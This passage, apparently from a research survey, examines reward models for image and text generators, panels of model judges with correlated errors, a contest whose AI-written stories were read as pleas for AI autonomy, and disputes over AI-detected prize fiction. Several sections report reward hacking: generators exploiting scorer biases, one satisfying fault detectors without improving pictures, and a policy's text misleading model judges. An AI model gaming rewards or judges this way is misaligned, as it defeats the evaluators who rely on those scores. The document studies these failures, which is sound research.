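HPS scored the clean picture higher in 108 pairs, little better than chance. In one pair showing rubber-soled shoes and a wooden chair, it gave the defective picture 0.336 and the clean one 0.329 (here without the factor of 100). LAION's aesthetic predictor scored the clean picture higher in only 84 pairs. The detector gave both pictures the same score in 143 pairs and ORM in 149, so those rewards usually did not penalize the defect. ImageReward did best among the existing scorers, favoring the clean picture in 68% of pairs,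 with ties counted as half.

The proposed remedy, ArtifactReward, prompts a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer whether a picture contains unrealistic defects. The score is the probability of "no" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". Hong and colleagues kept the Qwen model's weights fixed and used about 200 labelled pictures to improve the prompt. A language model repeatedly reviewed the mistakes and rewrote the prompt. The final prompt mentions lighting, object placement and blending errors, and tells the model to ignore deliberate artistic styles. ArtifactReward ranked 161 of the 202 pairs correctly and tied on two, for an accuracy of 80%.

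They then added ArtifactReward to each training run. The table shows the scores GPT-4o gave on WISE, a benchmark for image generators. Higher scores are better.

| Reward in training | Realism, 1B model | Aesthetics, 1B | Realism, 7B model | Aesthetics, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.355 | 0.379 | 0.547 | 0.553 |
| HPS | 0.452 | 0.612 | 0.475 | 0.653 |
| HPS and ArtifactReward | 0.576 | 0.547 | 0.661 | 0.582 |
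| Detector | 0.410 | 0.440 | 0.517 | 0.544 |
| Detector and ArtifactReward | 0.555 | 0.507 | 0.630 | 0.547 |
| HPS and detector | 0.481 | 0.596 | 0.570 | 0.676 |
| HPS, detector and ArtifactReward | 0.577 | 0.521 | 0.647 | 0.588 |

In the larger model's marks, HPS alone raised the aesthetic score and lowered realism, which matches what Hong and colleagues saw in the pictures. In the smaller model's marks, every reward appeared to improve realism, despite the bent rackets and extra limbs. A developer who had only the smaller model's marks would have missed the loss of realism.

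ArtifactReward raised realism in every run but lowered the aesthetic score whenever the reward included HPS. Hong and colleagues consider the lower score an acceptable trade-off for less exaggerated colour. GPT-4o gave the scores, so they don't measure whether viewers would agree.

Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, argue that adding up rewards has a deeper flaw, because the highest score a good picture can reach differs from prompt to prompt. If training pushes a picture of a plain white mug towards the same score as one of a mountain sunset, the generator can reach it only by adding things that the scorer overrates. Reweighting the rewards doesn't remove this pressure.

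One method sets a separate target for each prompt. It generates several pictures, keeps those that no other picture equals or beats on every score, and trains the generator to make pictures like them. In human evaluations, the method won nearly 80% of the time. Yet only 17.1% of its pictures beat the original generator's on all four scores, so the rewards still conflicted for most pictures.

### Unrequested people and a drift towards anime

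A February 2026 paper by Liu, Yang and colleagues introduced DiNa-LRM, a scorer built from a diffusion model. It scores the compressed, partly noisy data that the generator processes, so training doesn't need to convert that data into a full picture for every score. This halved the peak memory of a training step compared with using the third Human Preference Score.

Noise hides details, so the scorer's formula makes weaker predictions for noisier pictures. If the scores of two clean pictures differ by 0.2 points, it predicts that people will choose the higher-scoring one 92% of the time, but only 60% of the time if 40% of each picture is noise. Training the scorer on many noise levels improved its accuracy on outside test sets.

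Researchers used scores from DiNa-LRM to train Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium by comparing groups of pictures. They kept PickScore out of training and used it as the reference for judging the results. Both scores rose early on. Later, PickScore stalled or fell, while DiNa-LRM's score levelled off or fluctuated.

By step 780, the generator sometimes added human figures when the prompt did not mention any. It also tended to switch to an anime or illustrated style unless the prompt asked for realism. Liu, Yang and colleagues noticed that DiNa-LRM gave higher scores to pictures with people in them. They do not explain the anime style. A scorer could learn either bias from people's sensible choices. For example, if people often preferred the portrait in a pair, the scorer may raise a picture's score for including a face, even when the prompt describes an empty landscape.

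PickScore's stall was a useful warning, but its scores sometimes favor attractive images over ones that match the prompt, so they may be slow to reflect an attractive figure that the prompt didn't request. The length of the run also matters. In a separate ReFL trial of only 150 steps, both scores rose together and the researchers saw no obvious hacking. In longer runs, a KL penalty and other restraints delayed hacking.

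### Five million votes and two checklists

Arena is a website where visitors compare pictures from two models without knowing which model made which. Ban and colleagues, who all work for the company that runs it, used votes from April 2025 to June 2026 on pictures from more than 100 models. They removed low-quality prompts and careless voters, but do not explain how they identified the careless voters. A rule that excluded people who often disagree with the majority would also remove minority tastes.

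They trained a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model to give each pair of prompt and picture a single Bradley–Terry score. During training, they made small random changes to the pictures' brightness, contrast and colours to make the scores depend less on such features.

Even with these precautions, the votes were not a sufficient reward. Ban and colleagues trained FLUX.2-dev, an open generator with 32 billion parameters, on the vote-based score alone. The score kept rising, but even the best version beat the original generator in only 50.7% of comparisons judged by Gemini 3.5 Flash. The generator also became steadily worse at following prompts.

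They therefore added a checklist of requested content. Gemini turned 10,000 prompts into 182,230 yes-or-no questions, about 18 per prompt, and a Qwen model answered them for each picture. One prompt was for a colouring page with a mandala made of moons, tiny skulls, cassettes and keys. If the picture has no skulls, the question of whether they are tiny automatically counts as "no". The reward is the share of questions answered "yes".

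Training a generator with a checklist of requested things encourages it to make each one obvious. A generator trained this way was asked for children's toys that appear only as shapes in the steam from a cup of tea, and it also put a solid wooden horse on the table. Ban and colleagues therefore added a second checklist for unwanted content. When they applied it to every prompt, the generator left out harmless background detail, so they used it only for the 31% of prompts that Gemini classed as strict. A request for a spaceship with no background is strict, while a request for a country road in an Impressionist style leaves room for flowers. Two of the researchers also classified 400 prompts and agreed with Gemini 89.5% of the time.

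They then examined 205 failures of the resulting generator and found two recurring faults. It added garbled writing to pictures, such as a napkin covered in meaningless letters. It also made pictures photographic when the prompt asked for another style, including one meant to look like a storybook by the illustrator Elsa Beskow. For each fault, they wrote a question that the Qwen model could answer during training. To detect the second fault, the model compared the picture with the untrained generator's version.

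Ban and colleagues put the three rewards on a common scale, on which the batch average is 0, before adding them. If a fault is detected in a picture, a preference score above 0 is reduced to 0, while a score below 0 stays as it is. Suppose a picture scores 1.5 for preference, 0.2 for requested content and 0.3 for avoiding unwanted content, for a total of 2.0. If it contains garbled writing, the 1.5 becomes 0 and the total falls to 0.5. This penalty is mild, because a picture with garbled writing can still score higher than a clean one that has the same scores on both checklists but a preference score of −0.5.

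### What each part added

The table shows how often FLUX.2-dev beat its untrained version after training with different rewards. Ban and colleagues ran each experiment with their own preference score and with PickScore. They had two language models judge the results on 1,000 prompts.

| Reward | Arena score, Gemini judging | PickScore, Gemini judging | Arena score, GPT-5.4 judging | PickScore, GPT-5.4 judging |
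|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference only | 50.7% | 46.1% | 41.7% | 51.7% |
| Preference and requested content | 58.9% | 57.7% | 55.7% | 53.7% |
| Also unwanted content, every prompt | 60.5% | 52.0% | 55.6% | 49.9% |
| Also unwanted content, strict prompts only | 64.2% | 58.1% | 56.1% | 61.1% |
| The same, with faults cancelling preference | 63.5% | 57.1% | 56.7% | 58.5% |
| The same, with a bonus for avoiding faults instead | 52.6% | 41.9% | 47.3% | 41.1% |
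| Average of two trained generators | 66.0% | 62.6% | 57.2% | 62.3% |

The checklist of requested content helped in all four columns, but on its own it won only 36.6% of comparisons judged by Gemini, so it can correct the preference score but not replace it. Adding more scores is no safer. A published recipe that combined PickScore, HPS and CLIP, with extra rewards for objects and lettering at some stages, won only 29.0%.

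Cancelling the preference score when a picture had detected faults did not raise the overall win rate. Giving a bonus for avoiding the faults was much worse, probably because the generator could then earn reward by satisfying the detectors instead of making a better picture. The best version averages the weights of two generators, one trained with the cancelling rule and one without. The two lost on largely different prompts, with only 92 shared between the first one's 234 clear losses and the second one's 204.

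The judges' results conflict on whether millions of Arena votes make a better reward than PickScore's older, much smaller dataset. In the last row, the Arena version is 3.4 points ahead with Gemini as judge, while the PickScore version is 5.1 points ahead with GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4 is the more independent judge, because Gemini models wrote the checklists and Gemini's verdicts determined which version of each generator to report. Each result comes from a single run.

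Training the reward model on more votes improved the generator, as judged by Gemini, but with diminishing returns. The generator beat its untrained version 53.7% of the time with a reward model trained on 10,000 pairs, 60.7% with 100,000, 61.1% with 500,000, and 64.2% with the full set.

Arena's visitors then compared the trained generators with others without knowing which was which. FLUX.2-dev rose from 1,133 to 1,202 on Arena's scale. On the usual Elo formula, a 69-point lead means the trained version would win 1/(1 + 10^(−69/400)), or about 60%, of direct comparisons with the earlier one. Ideogram 4, a second open generator, rose by about 20 points to 1,224 (a win rate of about 53%). That put it ahead of every other open model on the leaderboard of 4 September 2026, but behind Google's nano-banana-2 at 1,261.

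These votes are good evidence that the whole training recipe pleases Arena's visitors. They are weaker evidence about its parts, because visitors never voted on a generator trained on preference alone. The FLUX version trained before the fault detectors existed had already reached 1,190, and the last stages added only 12 points, which is less than the margin of error.

### A quick look, and the viewers who never vote

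According to Ban and colleagues, pairwise votes capture appearance well but carry little information about whether every requested object is present. People who vote on pictures for their own prompts know what they wanted but may not check that the picture includes it. The average prompt in Ban and colleagues' training set produced 18 questions, and few people would check 18 details before voting.

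The paper does not report how long voters looked. If many of them decide at a glance, their votes mainly reward what stands out at once, such as strong colour, a face or a polished finish, and they can easily miss garbled letters on a napkin. A good first impression may be enough for a picture that people will scroll past on a phone, but it is a poor guide for a colouring page or a poster with text, which people look at for longer. As with stock phrases in stories, a voter who sees only one pair cannot tell that a generator gives everything the same look.

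Training against DiNa-LRM moved pictures towards anime, while training against Arena's votes moved them towards photographs. The generators and training methods also differed, so the votes may not be the only cause. Still, a taste shared by all viewers can't explain either change in style.

Ban and colleagues do not report their voters' age, country or occupation. The voters chose to visit a website that compares AI models, and the prompts used to train the generators were all in English. PickScore's users came from Twitter, Facebook, Discord and Reddit, and some contributed far more than others. Kirstain and colleagues reduced the weight of prompts with many examples but describe no such correction for prolific users. *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) could set aside 50 choices from each of the 631 most active users and still have enough left to model their individual tastes.

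The person who types a prompt often shares the picture with people who don't vote on it, such as a child who gets a colouring page or a client who commissioned a poster. Professional illustrators may vote on Arena, but the data doesn't identify them or give their votes extra weight. Someone who grew up with Elsa Beskow's books would immediately see that a photographic picture is wrong for her style, but a voter who has never heard of her may choose it because it looks more impressive.

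## Panels of human and machine judges

In 1982 the psychologist Teresa Amabile published the Consensual Assessment Technique, which counts a product as creative to the extent that suitable observers independently agree that it is. The researcher gives everyone the same task, such as making a collage or writing a short poem, and recruits judges who know the field. The judges get no definition of creativity. Each works alone, sees the products in a random order and rates them against one another rather than against the field's masterpieces. The researcher uses the average ratings only if the judges agree closely enough.

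### What agreement can validate

If r is the average correlation between two judges' ratings, the reliability of the average of n judges is

n·r / (1 + (n − 1)·r).

With r at 0.3, which is fairly loose agreement, the average score from ten judges has a reliability of 3/3.7, or 0.81. A second panel of ten similar judges would produce averages that correlate with the first panel's at about that level. The scores therefore reflect something in the work that judges of this kind respond to, and not just ten people's moods.

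The formula can't show what that something is, since ten judges who all reward long words would also agree very well. Amabile's judges also rate qualities such as technical skill, so a researcher can check whether they use "creative" to mean only "neatly made". But this check would miss a habit that all the judges picked up in the same training, as with expert editors.

Agreement is also much weaker evidence of quality if the judges discuss a work before scoring it. Two judges may then give a poem the same mark because one persuaded the other.

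### Three judges who are each right 70% of the time

When a right answer exists, the benefit of a panel is easy to calculate. Suppose three judges are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent. All three are right in 34.3% of cases (0.7³), and exactly two are right in another 44.1% (3 × 0.7² × 0.3), so the majority is right 78.4% of the time. With five such judges the majority is right 83.7% of the time, and with nine, 90.1%. The Marquis de Condorcet proved in 1785 that the majority's accuracy approaches 100% as judges are added, as long as each is better than chance and votes independently.

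If judges who are each right 70% of the time share every error, their majority verdict is also right 70% of the time, however many judges there are. If they share only some errors, the majority is more accurate than that, but less accurate than if the judges were fully independent. For example, if three judges give the same verdict on half the cases and vote independently on the other half, their majority is right 74.2% of the time.

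A panel can also do worse than its best member. If one judge is right 85% of the time and two are right 65% of the time, the majority is right only 80.9% of the time, even if their errors are independent, because the two weaker judges sometimes outvote the strong one when it is right.

### Three small models in place of GPT-4

Work on machine panels usually starts from *Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024), a paper from the company Cohere. It replaced GPT-4 as a judge with three smaller models from different developers: Cohere's Command R, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku and OpenAI's GPT-3.5. The aim was to reduce a judge's bias towards its own developer's models. The panel decided right-or-wrong verdicts by vote, but marks from 1 to 5 were averaged because three judges often had no majority.

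On three sets of factual questions, the judges decided whether an answer contained the reference answer. The panel's agreement with human annotators, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance, 1 for perfect), was 0.76, 0.91 and 0.87, compared with 0.63, 0.84 and 0.83 for GPT-4. The best single member of the panel scored 0.75, 0.90 and 0.87, so nearly all of the lead over GPT-4 came from using small models that happened to suit the task. Combining them added at most 0.01, though it meant the researchers didn't have to know in advance which member would be best. GPT-4 improved from 0.63 to 0.73 on the first set when its prompt told it not to overthink.

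Voting helped more when the judges ranked chatbots. The panel's ranking had a correlation of 0.92 with the public's ranking on Chatbot Arena, compared with 0.88 for its best members and 0.82 for GPT-4. GPT-4 ranked another version of GPT-4 second, while the public ranked it fourth. This kind of favouritism differs between judges, so averaging can cancel some of it.

The panel cost $1.25 per million tokens read and $4.25 per million written, compared with $10 and $30 for GPT-4 Turbo. The lower price is still a good reason to use a panel. However, most of the tests checked answers against a reference, which Verga and colleagues describe as essentially fuzzy string matching, so the results don't show that three small models can judge a story.

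### Nine judges, about two votes

Different developers' models make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if their errors were random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

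Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured what this does to a panel. His nine judges came from seven model families. On two of his four test sets they decided how one sentence relates to another, and on a third they chose the likelier of two explanations. A hundred people had labelled each item in these three sets, and their majority counted as correct. If ρ is the average correlation between two judges' errors, the panel is worth

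n / (1 + (n − 1)·ρ)

independent votes. On the first set ρ was 0.391, so nine judges were worth 9/4.13, or 2.18. No number of similar judges could be worth more than 1/ρ, about 2.6.

| Test set | Effective votes | Majority of nine | Best single judge | Forecast if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (how sentences relate) | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI (how sentences relate) | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
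| AlphaNLI (likelier explanation) | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench (better response) | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The panel scored 0.2 points higher than its best judge in one case and 2.5 to 6.5 points lower in the others. Picking the best judge requires correct labels, which a developer may not have. Weighting the votes by accuracy or by estimated error rates made little difference, and asking the judges to reason first increased the correlation. Unanimity was much weaker evidence than it appears. When all nine judges agreed on the first set, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. If their errors had been independent, that would have happened in about one in 5,000 cases.

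This formula has the same denominator as the one for reliability. Amabile's method counts correlation between judges' ratings as a success, while Kohli counts correlation between their errors as a loss. A story has no correct label, so nobody can tell from the ratings alone how much of the correlation comes from shared insight and how much from shared error.

Kohli estimates that ten human labels are worth 4.0 to 5.8 votes, about twice the figure for the models. The comparison favours people because he simulated the human votes by drawing them independently from all the labels for an item, and a mistake that most people make counts as the right answer.

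Newer judges still make correlated errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an error correlation of 0.56 among GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which makes the three equivalent to 1.4 independent votes. On one set of preference pairs, their majority vote was right 93.3% of the time, compared with an average of about 92% for the individual models. A mixed panel of eleven frontier and small open models was equivalent to 3.8 independent votes but was right on only 91.5% of the pairs, because it included much weaker judges. On a second set, about safety, the frontier models lost most of their advantage and the mixed panel was right more often, by 71.3% to 68.0%. Diversity therefore helps when the added judges aren't much less accurate than the others.

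Choosing judges who complement one another works slightly better than choosing them on accuracy alone. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) found that 32 judges were worth only about two independent votes when errors were counted as right or wrong. They then took panels of the five or seven most accurate judges and replaced at most two members, which raised accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 points. The judges they removed were among the six most accurate but duplicated others on the panel, and the replacements ranked 15th or lower.

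A panel can be useful even when it has few effective votes. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of labels for online shopping, 21 combinations of model and prompt amounted to about 2.6 effective votes, yet the panel beat each judge on its own. Changing the model reduced the correlation between judges more than changing the prompt did. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) combined language models with a different type of judge, specialised decision models, but found only small gains because the errors of the two types were also correlated.

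None of these studies used fiction, but they suggest that using a panel's average score as a reward would reduce the effect of one judge's quirks, but not of a preference that several models share, such as one for literary nonsense. If only one of three judges overrates stock similes by 3 points, the average overrates them by 1, and the writer gains less from using them. If all three judges overrate them by 3 points, so does the average, and training encourages similes as much as it would with one judge. The text that the Llama policy used to mislead gpt-oss-120b also misled GPT-4.1, so a panel of those two would have rewarded it.

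### Debating agents and a single judge for Chinese greetings

In *Igniting Creative Writing in Small Language Models*, Wei, Lu and colleagues (2025) compared a training signal from a group of model judges with one from a single model judge. They used these signals to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to write Chinese greetings for occasions such as the Spring Festival or a friend's new car.

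The agents divide the work instead of voting. One fetches examples of good greetings, a second argues for the greeting being judged, and a third against it. A fourth weighs their arguments, and a fifth reviews the decision and can overturn it. The researchers turned the results into 7,896 preference pairs and used them to train an ordinary scalar reward model.

The single judge scores a greeting 1 or 0 according to written principles. Two other models help improve the judge's prompt. One writes bad greetings that are hard to tell from good ones. When the judge gets one wrong, the other analyses the mistake and suggests a correction.

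Wei and colleagues labelled 2,000 greetings good or bad by how often users clicked on and copied them. The group judged 87.6% of them correctly, compared with 85.5% for the single judge. Without the agent that argues in favour during the debate, the group recognised only 7.4% of the good greetings, and without the one that argues against, it accepted nearly every greeting.

Trained evaluators then rated each writer's greetings. The table shows the share they considered acceptable. "Examples first" means the writer was fine-tuned on sample greetings before training on the reward.

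| Training | Common occasions | Other occasions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.6% | 53.8% |
| Examples only | 90.0% | 86.2% |
| Examples first, then group's reward model | 94.6% | 91.2% |
| Examples first, then single judge | 93.0% | 90.2% |
| Single judge only | 95.0% | 92.4% |
| Group's reward model only | Did not converge | Did not converge |

The scores hardly support Wei and colleagues' conclusion that the single judge is clearly better. All the percentages are multiples of 0.2, so each column probably covers 500 greetings. If so, the two methods' best writers differ by two greetings in one column and six in the other. When both methods started from the fine-tuned writer, the group's reward model was slightly ahead.

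The single judge is more practical because it needed neither the preference pairs nor the earlier fine-tuning. But the experiment compares a scalar reward model with a judge that scores writers directly, so it can't show whether five agents judge better than one. A pass mark also gives little signal once most drafts pass. If 95% of greetings pass, all eight drafts in a group will pass about two times in three, and those groups give GRPO nothing to train on.

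### A theme that contest judges reportedly missed

People can also share a blind spot. In 2026 the company Hyperstition ran Unslop, a contest for AI-written fiction. Rhorst's *Machining Friction* describes the company's earlier release of five thousand AI-generated novels in which the AI is a friendly companion. According to a commenter on the forum Hacker News, each contest entry had to be the unedited output of a single prompt.

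The pseudonymous essayist Gwern then claimed that a large fraction of the stories could be read as allegories about chatbots. These stories usually dwell on how powerless an AI is and suggest that it deserves more autonomy, even when they are about elves or debt collectors. Most judges did not notice this while reading the semifinalists, according to Gwern's write-up, as quoted by commenters in the Hacker News thread *2026 Unslop AI-Written Fiction Contest Results*. Gwern adds, in a passage quoted in The Common Reader's *The 2026 Hyperstition Unslop AI fiction writing contest*, that none of the judges had expected it or was looking for it.

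One reader found no AI allegory in "The Tallyman", a finalist about a supernatural debt collector, and thought the obsession with AI was more likely to come from whoever saw one than from the author. This reader wrote that Senator McCarthy would have found Communism in half of the stories. Gwern replied that the collector speaks like a clerk, offering help but unable to break its rules, and seems to regret what they make it do. Another reader agreed that the collector stands for an AI but couldn't find the moral.

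The index page *'fiction by AI' tag* lists Gwern as co-author of the contest's own page, so he is not a detached observer. His reading also came after the fact, and a determined reader can find a theme of servitude in a lot of fiction. Researchers could test his reading fairly with a method like Amabile's. They would mix the entries with human stories in the same genres, hide who wrote what, and ask readers working alone to say what each story is about. If readers mentioned AI as often for the human stories, the theme would come from the readers rather than the entries.

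If Gwern is right, more judges of the same kind would not have helped. As with stock phrases, a judge who scores one story at a time can't see that trapped, rule-bound characters recur across stories, and can reasonably treat each one as that story's own idea.

### Prize juries and a detector

Literary prizes had a different problem in 2026 because their judges believed they were reading human work. UnHerd (2026) reports that readers of the magazine *Granta*, rather than its editors or the prize's judges, first objected to a story honoured by the Commonwealth Short Story Prize. The detection company Pangram then ran its program on the prize's regional winners since 2012. Pangram's *ai is writing prize winning fiction* reports that the program flagged one of the five winners from 2025 and three of the five from 2026.

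The writers denied using AI. The Commonwealth Foundation spent a month interviewing them and reviewing their drafts, notes and time-stamped files. It concluded that they had not used AI to write the winning stories, but kept the details confidential. CNN reported in October that Pangram's chief executive had offered to withdraw the claims if the Foundation shared its findings and they convinced him, and that the Foundation refused. This account comes from The Algorithmic Bridge, a newsletter that sides firmly with Pangram. It also relays a report in *The Atlantic* that Pangram had flagged the winner of the 2026 Caine Prize for African Writing. The organisers opened an investigation, and the author's agency maintains that the work is his own.

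A detector's verdict doesn't prove who wrote a story. The Algorithmic Bridge puts Pangram's rate of false alarms at 1 in 24,000. If that rate held for these stories, the chance of a false alarm among about 75 regional winners would be roughly 1 in 320, and four would be practically impossible. But that calculation assumes the alarms are independent, just as a naive count of votes does. If the program wrongly flags some feature common in recent prose, such as phrasing writers have picked up from chatbots, a single fault could produce all four. The clean record before 2025 makes a general bias against the prize's authors less likely, but it can't rule out a fault that affects only newer writing. The program also analyzes only the finished text, whereas the Foundation saw drafts.

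The disputes are weaker evidence about the juries' taste than the commentary suggests. A judge who admired a story may have been right about it even if an AI wrote it, and spotting machine prose is a different skill from judging fiction. Prize juries also usually choose a winner by discussion. Discussion can correct an oversight, as it did when OpenAI's researchers compared summaries, but it also means that a unanimous jury provides fewer independent opinions than it has members. If a prize forbids AI writing, its organisers could ask finalists for drafts and notes before the award instead of relying on judges to detect it from the text.

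## One score for readers who disagree

A prize jury has to settle on one winner, but a text generator could write plainly for one reader and ornately for another. Training against a single score discourages this, because a text gets the same score whoever reads it.

### Sixty mild preferences and forty strong ones

Suppose 100 readers compare a plain version of a paragraph with an ornate one. Sixty slightly prefer the plain version, and getting it instead of the ornate one is worth 1 unit of benefit to each of them. The other forty strongly prefer the ornate version, and getting it instead is worth 4 units to each. The plain version wins a vote by 60 to 40, but giving it to everyone produces only 60 units of benefit, while giving everyone the ornate version produces 160.

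A reward model fitted to these votes scores A higher by ln(0.6/0.4) = ln 1.5, or about 0.41. If a policy starts out equally likely to write either version, at the KL-penalised optimum it writes A 60% of the time with a KL weight of 1. With a weight of 0.1, the odds in favour of A rise to 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, and it writes A about 98% of the time.

| What readers get | Readers who get the version they prefer | Total benefit |
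|---|---|---|
| A 98% of the time (KL weight 0.1) | 60% | 62 |
| A 60% of the time (KL weight 1) | 52% | 100 |
| Always B | 40% | 160 |
| Each reader's own preference | 100% | 220 |

The heavier penalty satisfies fewer readers but produces more benefit, because the forty care much more. Reaching a total of 220 requires knowing who is reading or letting readers choose. The totals assume that a unit of benefit means the same to every reader, which votes can't establish.

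### How a fitted score adds up the votes

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) studies reward models trained on labels that depend on something missing from the model's input ("hidden context"), such as the rater's identity or the criterion the rater had in mind. The paper proves that with random pairs and unlimited labels, the fitted scores rank texts by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each text by its average share of the votes against the other texts.

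Bradley–Terry scores fit best when the formula predicts the same total share of wins for each text as the labellers gave it. A text with more wins overall therefore gets a higher score, regardless of which texts it beat.

With only two texts, this is a majority vote. When a third text is added, a clumsy, ornate draft called C, the sixty rank the texts A, B, C. The forty like ornament so much that they rank them B, C, A.

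| Text | Votes against A | Votes against B | Votes against C | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (plain) | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B (ornate) | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C (clumsy ornate) | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

B now scores highest, although sixty readers still prefer A to B. A clumsy plain draft would have increased A's lead instead. So the ranking of two good texts can depend on which bad ones the labellers saw.

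The rule also gives raters a reason to lie. If the forty really preferred A to C, A would win with a count of 80% if they voted honestly. By claiming to prefer C, they lower A's count to 60% and get the result they want. Siththaranjan and colleagues identify this incentive as a weakness of training on human feedback.

A single fitted score correctly ranks texts by average benefit if the differences between raters behave like random noise of the same kind for every text. Many disputes about summaries in OpenAI's project were probably like this, since discussion resolved most of them. A lasting division over ornate prose is not noise of this kind. Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that no method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from anonymous comparisons alone, even with unlimited data.

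### How much average benefit a score can lose

In the example, readers always voted for the option they preferred. Real readers are less consistent, especially when they hardly care, so their consistency is some evidence of how strongly they feel. If each reader followed the Bradley–Terry formula with the benefits above, the sixty would pick A 73% of the time and the forty would pick B 98% of the time. B would then win 55% of the votes, and a policy with a KL weight of 0.1 would write B about 90% of the time.

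In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) assume that readers waver in this way and ask how badly training can still go. They measure this by distortion, the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average benefit to the average benefit the trained policy delivers. Benefits run from 0 to 1, and a constant, here called t, sets how reliably people choose what they prefer. At t = 5, a person who values one text at 1 and another at 0 picks the first 99.3% of the time.

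If each person supplies one comparison, every method has a distortion of at least

(t/2) · (1 + e^(−t)) / (1 − e^(−t)).

At t = 5 this is 2.5, so in the worst case readers get about 40% of the benefit they could have had. The standard method fits one reward model and trains against it. Without a KL limit, its distortion is roughly t or more when t is large, about twice the unavoidable minimum. With a KL limit, its distortion can grow exponentially with t. Nash learning, an alternative, gets close to the minimum in both settings. It looks for the policy that does best in direct comparisons against the strongest rival policy within the KL limit.

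These are worst cases, and nobody has shown that readers of fiction come close to them. Nash learning would not help in the original example either. The data don't record how much the forty care, and with firm votes A beats B head to head, so Nash learning also chooses A.

### A river in most of the answers

If training pushes a model toward whatever wins most votes, its answers should resemble one another. Jiang, Chai and colleagues tested for this in *Artificial Hivemind* (NeurIPS 2025), using Infinity-Chat, a collection of 26,070 open-ended prompts that people had sent to a chatbot. About 58% of the prompts asked for creative content. The researchers had each model answer 100 of the prompts 50 times each, then converted the answers into vectors and measured their similarity, where 1 means the vectors point in the same direction.

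The average similarity exceeded 0.8 for 79% of the combinations of model and prompt. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, averaging between 0.71 and 0.82. Two Qwen models asked for a motto for a page about wealth and self-help both wrote "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself". Models from different developers also used the same whole phrases when asked for an advertisement for phone cases.

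Jiang and colleagues compared these figures with pairs of answers to unrelated prompts, which scored between 0.1 and 0.2. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object that any two sensible answers to the same question will score higher than that. They used the original answers to find pairs that responded to the same prompt with different ideas. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of them exceeded 0.8. In the original study, 61.2% of same-prompt pairs exceeded 0.8, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. That is still two to three times the rate for pairs with different ideas, but the difference is much smaller than the first comparison suggested.

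The two papers also disagree about the request for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues saw two groups of answers, one calling time a river and the other a weaver. Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label 2,150 of the original answers and found that 90.2% mentioned a river and only 3.3% mentioned weaving. That leaves one dominant image and many rare ones, which is hardly better for a reader who wants a fresh metaphor.

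Neither paper establishes how varied people's answers would be. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so human writers might also use that metaphor often. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online but discarded the data because they suspected that language models had written most of them. Old posts from r/WritingPrompts could supply a baseline for stories, since many prompts there received several human replies before chatbots became common.

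### Twenty-five ratings for each answer

Jiang and colleagues also tested the scorers. They collected 25 ratings for each of 750 answers and 25 choices for each of 500 pairs, for a total of 31,250 labels. Most preference datasets have only a few labels per item, too few to distinguish an answer that everyone finds decent from one that half the raters love and half dislike.

Six reward models and four LLM judges then scored the same answers. Their scores matched the average human rating less well when raters disagreed about an answer, and also when the answers had similar average quality. The second result matters for training because readers may have different favourites among equally good answers. At a low KL weight, even a small undeserved gap in score can make the policy write one of these answers far more often.

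Part of the drop in agreement is unavoidable because, once researchers remove the clearly good and clearly bad answers, the order of the rest is harder for any scorer to predict. A second group of 25 people rating the same answers would show how well a scorer could have done.

### Five models and the story they imitate

Whole stories show the same narrowing in their plots. In *StoryScope*, Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues (2026) used a language model to infer a writing prompt from each of 10,272 published short stories by people. They then gave every prompt to five models from different developers, which each wrote one story per prompt, for a total of 51,336 after 24 refusals. One of the five, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, also answered 304 questions about every story, such as how often it jumps in time and whether the protagonist's choice resolves the plot. On a sample of 240 answers, the model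 agreed closely with people.

| Feature | AI stories | Human stories |
|---|---|---|
| The narrator explains the theme | 77% | 52% |
| No subplots | 79% | 57% |
| The protagonist's choices bring about the resolution | 69% | 46% |
| Emotion appears mainly as bodily sensation | 81% | 38% |
| A morally ambivalent protagonist | 38% | 59% |

A classifier that used these answers, excluding those about style, separated human from AI stories with an F1 score of 93.2%, averaged over the two classes. The five models' stories lay close together. Human stories were spread about a fifth more widely around their average than a typical model's stories were around theirs.

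Russell and colleagues also report that the human story was the rarest of the six versions 57.8% of the time, compared with 16.7% by chance. That figure overstates the difference in variety because they measured rarity by distance to the nearest other stories, and five out of six stories in the collection came from AI. A human story therefore had fewer stories of its own kind nearby. The wider spread of the human stories doesn't have this problem, but many authors wrote them, while each model counts as a single author. One novelist's collected stories might also look narrow.

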